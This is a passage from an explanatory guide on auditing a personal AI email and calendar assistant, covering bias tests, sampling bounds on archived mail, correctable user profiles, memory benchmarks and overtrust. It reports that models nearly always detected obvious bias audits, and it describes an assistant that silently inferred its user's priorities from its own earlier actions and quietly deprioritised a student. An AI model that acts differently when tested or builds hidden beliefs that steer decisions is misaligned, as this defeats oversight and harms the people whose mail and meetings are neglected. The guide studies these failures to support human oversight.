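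An audit may also find no bias because of how the test was designed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant effect after they corrected for the false positives, about two, that so many comparisons would produce by chance. But the models nearly always detected an obvious audit. When two applications were otherwise identical, the models declared a tie, whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby. Like the models that chose which academic to help, they also favoured the first applicant listed, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study.

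Maya should therefore test the two identical requests separately, each mixed in with ordinary mail. She should also give the invented sender a similar history. Otherwise the assistant will be comparing a student it knows with a stranger. Even a perfect swap test shows only whether names and titles affect decisions. An assistant could ignore them and still misjudge how much Maya cares about deadlines.

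### Auditing what Maya never saw

None of these tests shows how much important mail the assistant has archived. For that, it can pick archived messages at random and ask Maya whether she would have wanted to see each one. Suppose she reviews 30 and would have wanted none of them. The true error rate could still be about 10%. If it is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* messages contains no mistakes is

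(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. A higher error rate would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

| Messages reviewed, with no mistakes | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If Maya finds no mistakes in *n* messages, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. If she finds one mistake among the 30, it rises to about 15%. Reviewing five messages every working day for six weeks without finding a mistake would lower it to 2%. If the assistant archives 1,000 messages a month, 2% still means up to 20 that she would have wanted to see.

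*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) describes an audit of this kind that Microsoft ran for its Hotmail service. Microsoft asked more than 200,000 volunteers to label randomly chosen messages from their own incoming mail, including messages the filter would have junked or deleted. Each volunteer received at most one request a day. The sample left out mail that Hotmail deleted immediately, such as messages from known spammers, so the audit could not detect mistakes in that mail.

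It also showed why nobody else can do Maya's audit for her. Chang and colleagues studied nearly identical messages sent to many people. About a quarter of the messages belonged to mailings that 20% to 80% of recipients called spam. Even the best possible filter would make mistakes on such mail if it treated everyone alike. Adding a simple model of how readily each user calls mail spam helped detect up to 40% more of the spam in this group at low false-alarm rates.

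A random sample is good for estimating an error rate but inefficient for finding particular mistakes. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated an auditor who checked decisions about scarce resources. When the auditor could review only one case per turn, the share of cases reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%, but the auditor remained about as good at spotting bias in the cases it did review. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first recovered much of the lost coverage.

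Maya could do the same by starting with declined requests and anything that mentions a deadline. But if the assistant chooses which decisions look risky, it will leave out the mistakes it is most confident about, so she also needs to check some decisions at random. She should include people who rarely write in the sample, too. If only two of 150 messages come from students, finding no mistakes gives her almost no evidence about how the assistant treats students. And if she recognises only 80% of the mistakes she is shown, a 2% bound rises to 2.5%.

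### A profile that Maya can correct

An audit can show that something is wrong without showing which inference caused it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user sees the conversation with an assistant but may not see the profile behind it. If Maya could read "Student meetings are low priority" in her profile, she could correct in ten seconds an error that an audit might take weeks to reveal.

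Much of such a profile would be new to her. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories in its sample without a detected request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic.

Maya also needs to know where each statement came from. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, some systems store only what the user said, while others also store their own conclusions about the user. Users can't tell which of these a reply rests on just because it sounds familiar. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that links every fact to the messages it came from and records whether it is the user's belief, something objective or something the assistant said. With such a record, Maya could see that "Student meetings are low priority" came from five moves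 the assistant had made itself.

Her approval wouldn't prove that the profile is right. GUM's participants rated its statements about them 6.47 for accuracy on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, although they had marked about a quarter of the individual statements wrong. One participant said people should use GUM instead of asking for zodiac signs, but horoscopes can also seem accurate because they are vague. A statement such as "Maya cares about deadlines" is easy to approve, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do on Thursday. PTIME's users were also just as satisfied when its model of their preferences was poor.

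Maya's approval is stronger evidence that a statement is true if she usually rejects false ones. Suppose 80% of the statements in the profile are true, and she approves 95% of those. If she skims and also approves 60% of the false ones, 86% of the statements she approves will be true. If she reads carefully and approves only 10% of the false ones, 97% will be. With her agreement, the assistant could add a few false statements to see how many she approves, and delete them afterwards.

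It helps to make the statements specific enough to be wrong. A statement such as "If a budget review clashes with a student's meeting in the last two weeks before a thesis deadline, you would send your figures and see the student" is harder to approve without thinking, and the assistant can later check it against what Maya does. Maya can still be mistaken about herself, so if her choices keep contradicting a statement she has approved, the assistant should ask about it again.

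### Two tests of memory

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how often assistants misjudge a user even when the relevant information is in their records. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 fictional users, each with 25 sessions spread over about a year. Later tasks depended on facts about the user and working habits that had come up in earlier sessions and that the user didn't repeat.

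In one case, a user asked for a digest of four emails. One was an urgent note from Dani, a close friend who had become her roommate, about the studio they shared. Another invited her to a loud networking event, the kind she dislikes. The memory system MemOS retrieved the right format for the digest but nothing about who Dani was. It also retrieved a stray record about reassigning tasks automatically without considering relationships. The digest passed every formal check, with the correct file name, headings, senders and priority column. But it recommended automatically reassigning Dani's note, and it scored zero on all three checks of whether it suited the user.

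If Maya glanced at a digest like this, she would probably see nothing wrong with it. These are the overall results for some of the systems:

| Source of the agent's memory | Successful sessions |
|---|---|
| Exactly the memories needed | 86.2% |
| PraxisMem, the researchers' own system | 40.8% |
| As much of the full history as would fit | 27.4% |
| Claude Code's built-in memory | 20.6% |
| MemOS | 14.5% |

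A session counted as successful if the agent used enough of the relevant memories, even if it didn't finish the whole task. The gap between the top row and the rest suggests that finding and connecting the right memories was a bigger problem than acting on them. Nobody repaired an agent's memory or its applications between sessions, so early mistakes could cause later ones. An analysis of three of the systems found that missing information became a less common cause of failure over the year. More often, an agent had the relevant facts but failed to connect them, or used a memory that didn't apply.

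The users were fictional, and the scores depend on the model doing the work. On a subset of eight users, switching to a stronger model raised PraxisMem's score from 43.1% to 49.8% and that of another agent's built-in memory from 10.0% to 31.0%. So Maya's assistant might do considerably better, but she couldn't tell from how its digests look.

The other benchmark, from *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests what agents do in 541 cases where their records don't settle what the user wants. A preference might depend on a situation the request leaves out, a habit might keep starting and stopping, or two sources might conflict. For example, Maya's records might show both that she prioritizes students before a deadline and that she never misses a budget review. If she writes, "Please sort out Thursday," the assistant should notice the conflict and ask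 her about it.

Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received all the relevant records. Two other models scored their replies from 0 to 4 on each of five skills. The best model's average total was below 15 out of 20. Asking for the missing information was the weakest skill for every model. The models were better at noticing and describing a conflict than at responding to it sensibly. Habits that kept changing were the hardest to handle, because models would recount the whole history accurately and then give advice as if the latest phase would last.

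Memory software often lost at least part of the conflict before it reached the model. When four systems had to extract the records from conversations, Letta kept the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If the model receives only the note about budget reviews, nothing in its input would prompt a question about students.

Simple rules such as "the most recent record wins" don't solve this, because they produce an answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. Yang and colleagues had models first choose how to respond, for example by asking the user, checking a source or suggesting a trial that was easy to reverse. This improved the results of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o but made little overall difference to Gemini's. The benchmark contains only unresolved conflicts, so it doesn't show how often these models would ask Maya about things her records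 already settle.

### Trusting the assistant too much

Maya will probably check less over time. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes handing an email inbox to Muse, Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. Siegler kept checking it at first, but after a few months felt comfortable giving up control because the agents seemed very good at picking out what mattered. Siegler jokes that anyone still waiting for a reply should blame the agent.

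This is one person's experience, and the agents may really be that good. But someone who no longer opens the inbox sees mainly what the agents show, which is poor evidence about what they leave out. Siegler still refused to let the agents write outgoing mail. Many people would do the same, although a message that never gets an answer can do as much harm as a badly worded reply.

Siegler's habit of getting a morning summary from each of the three agents is a useful check, even if that wasn't its purpose. Suppose one agent flags 20 important messages and another flags 15, with 12 on both lists. If they make mistakes independently, there are about 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25, important messages in total. Together the agents flagged 23, so both would have missed about two. The number they missed is probably higher, because similar models tend to overlook the same things.

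Maya can reasonably check less once the assistant has proved reliable, but she shouldn't set the rate by her sense that all is well. She could decide in advance to audit five random messages a day until 150 in a row are clean, then one a day indefinitely. She should start over at five a day when there is a new model, a new job or a new member of her group, since the old results may no longer apply.

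### Repairing the damage

Suppose an audit in April finds that Maya's assistant has been wrong about the student since January. The assistant has to delete "Student meetings are low priority" and everything it concluded from that belief, including the five calendar entries it mistook for her choices. Without those entries, the probability that she ranks the director higher drops from more than 99% back to 60%.

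A good record makes this much easier. *Reglos* stores both when a fact holds and when the system learned it. If the assistant also logs which beliefs it used for each decision, it can list everything it did because of the wrong one. The list might contain nine moved meetings, four unanswered messages and a declined request to read a chapter. The assistant should keep enough of the old record to explain what happened, but it should erase anything sensitive that Maya wants gone. Some software doesn't erase data by default. For example, *A Life of Its Own* describes a memory component that moves faded memories to an archive.

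The assistant should then sort the list by what Maya can still fix. The chapter comes first if the student is still working on it. The four messages may still need answers, but nobody can recover the hours lost in February. Automatically undoing all the moves would cause new trouble, because other people have since planned around them.

The student may already have drawn conclusions, perhaps that Maya has lost interest in the thesis, and correcting the profile won't change that. Maya could say that her scheduling went wrong, that the student's work matters to her, and that she has kept two hours free next week to read the chapter. She should say this herself, since an apology written by the assistant might only confirm the student's fears. Blaming the software would be accurate but incomplete, because she chose to let it manage her calendar. She doesn't need to apologise to everyone on the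 list, because a colleague who wasn't bothered by a postponed lunch would learn only that the assistant had ranked them low.

The assistant could easily overcorrect and start putting the student ahead of everyone. It has learned only that its old evidence was bad, which doesn't support the opposite ranking. For the next few months, it should ask Maya before moving any student's meeting and write down its prediction before she answers.
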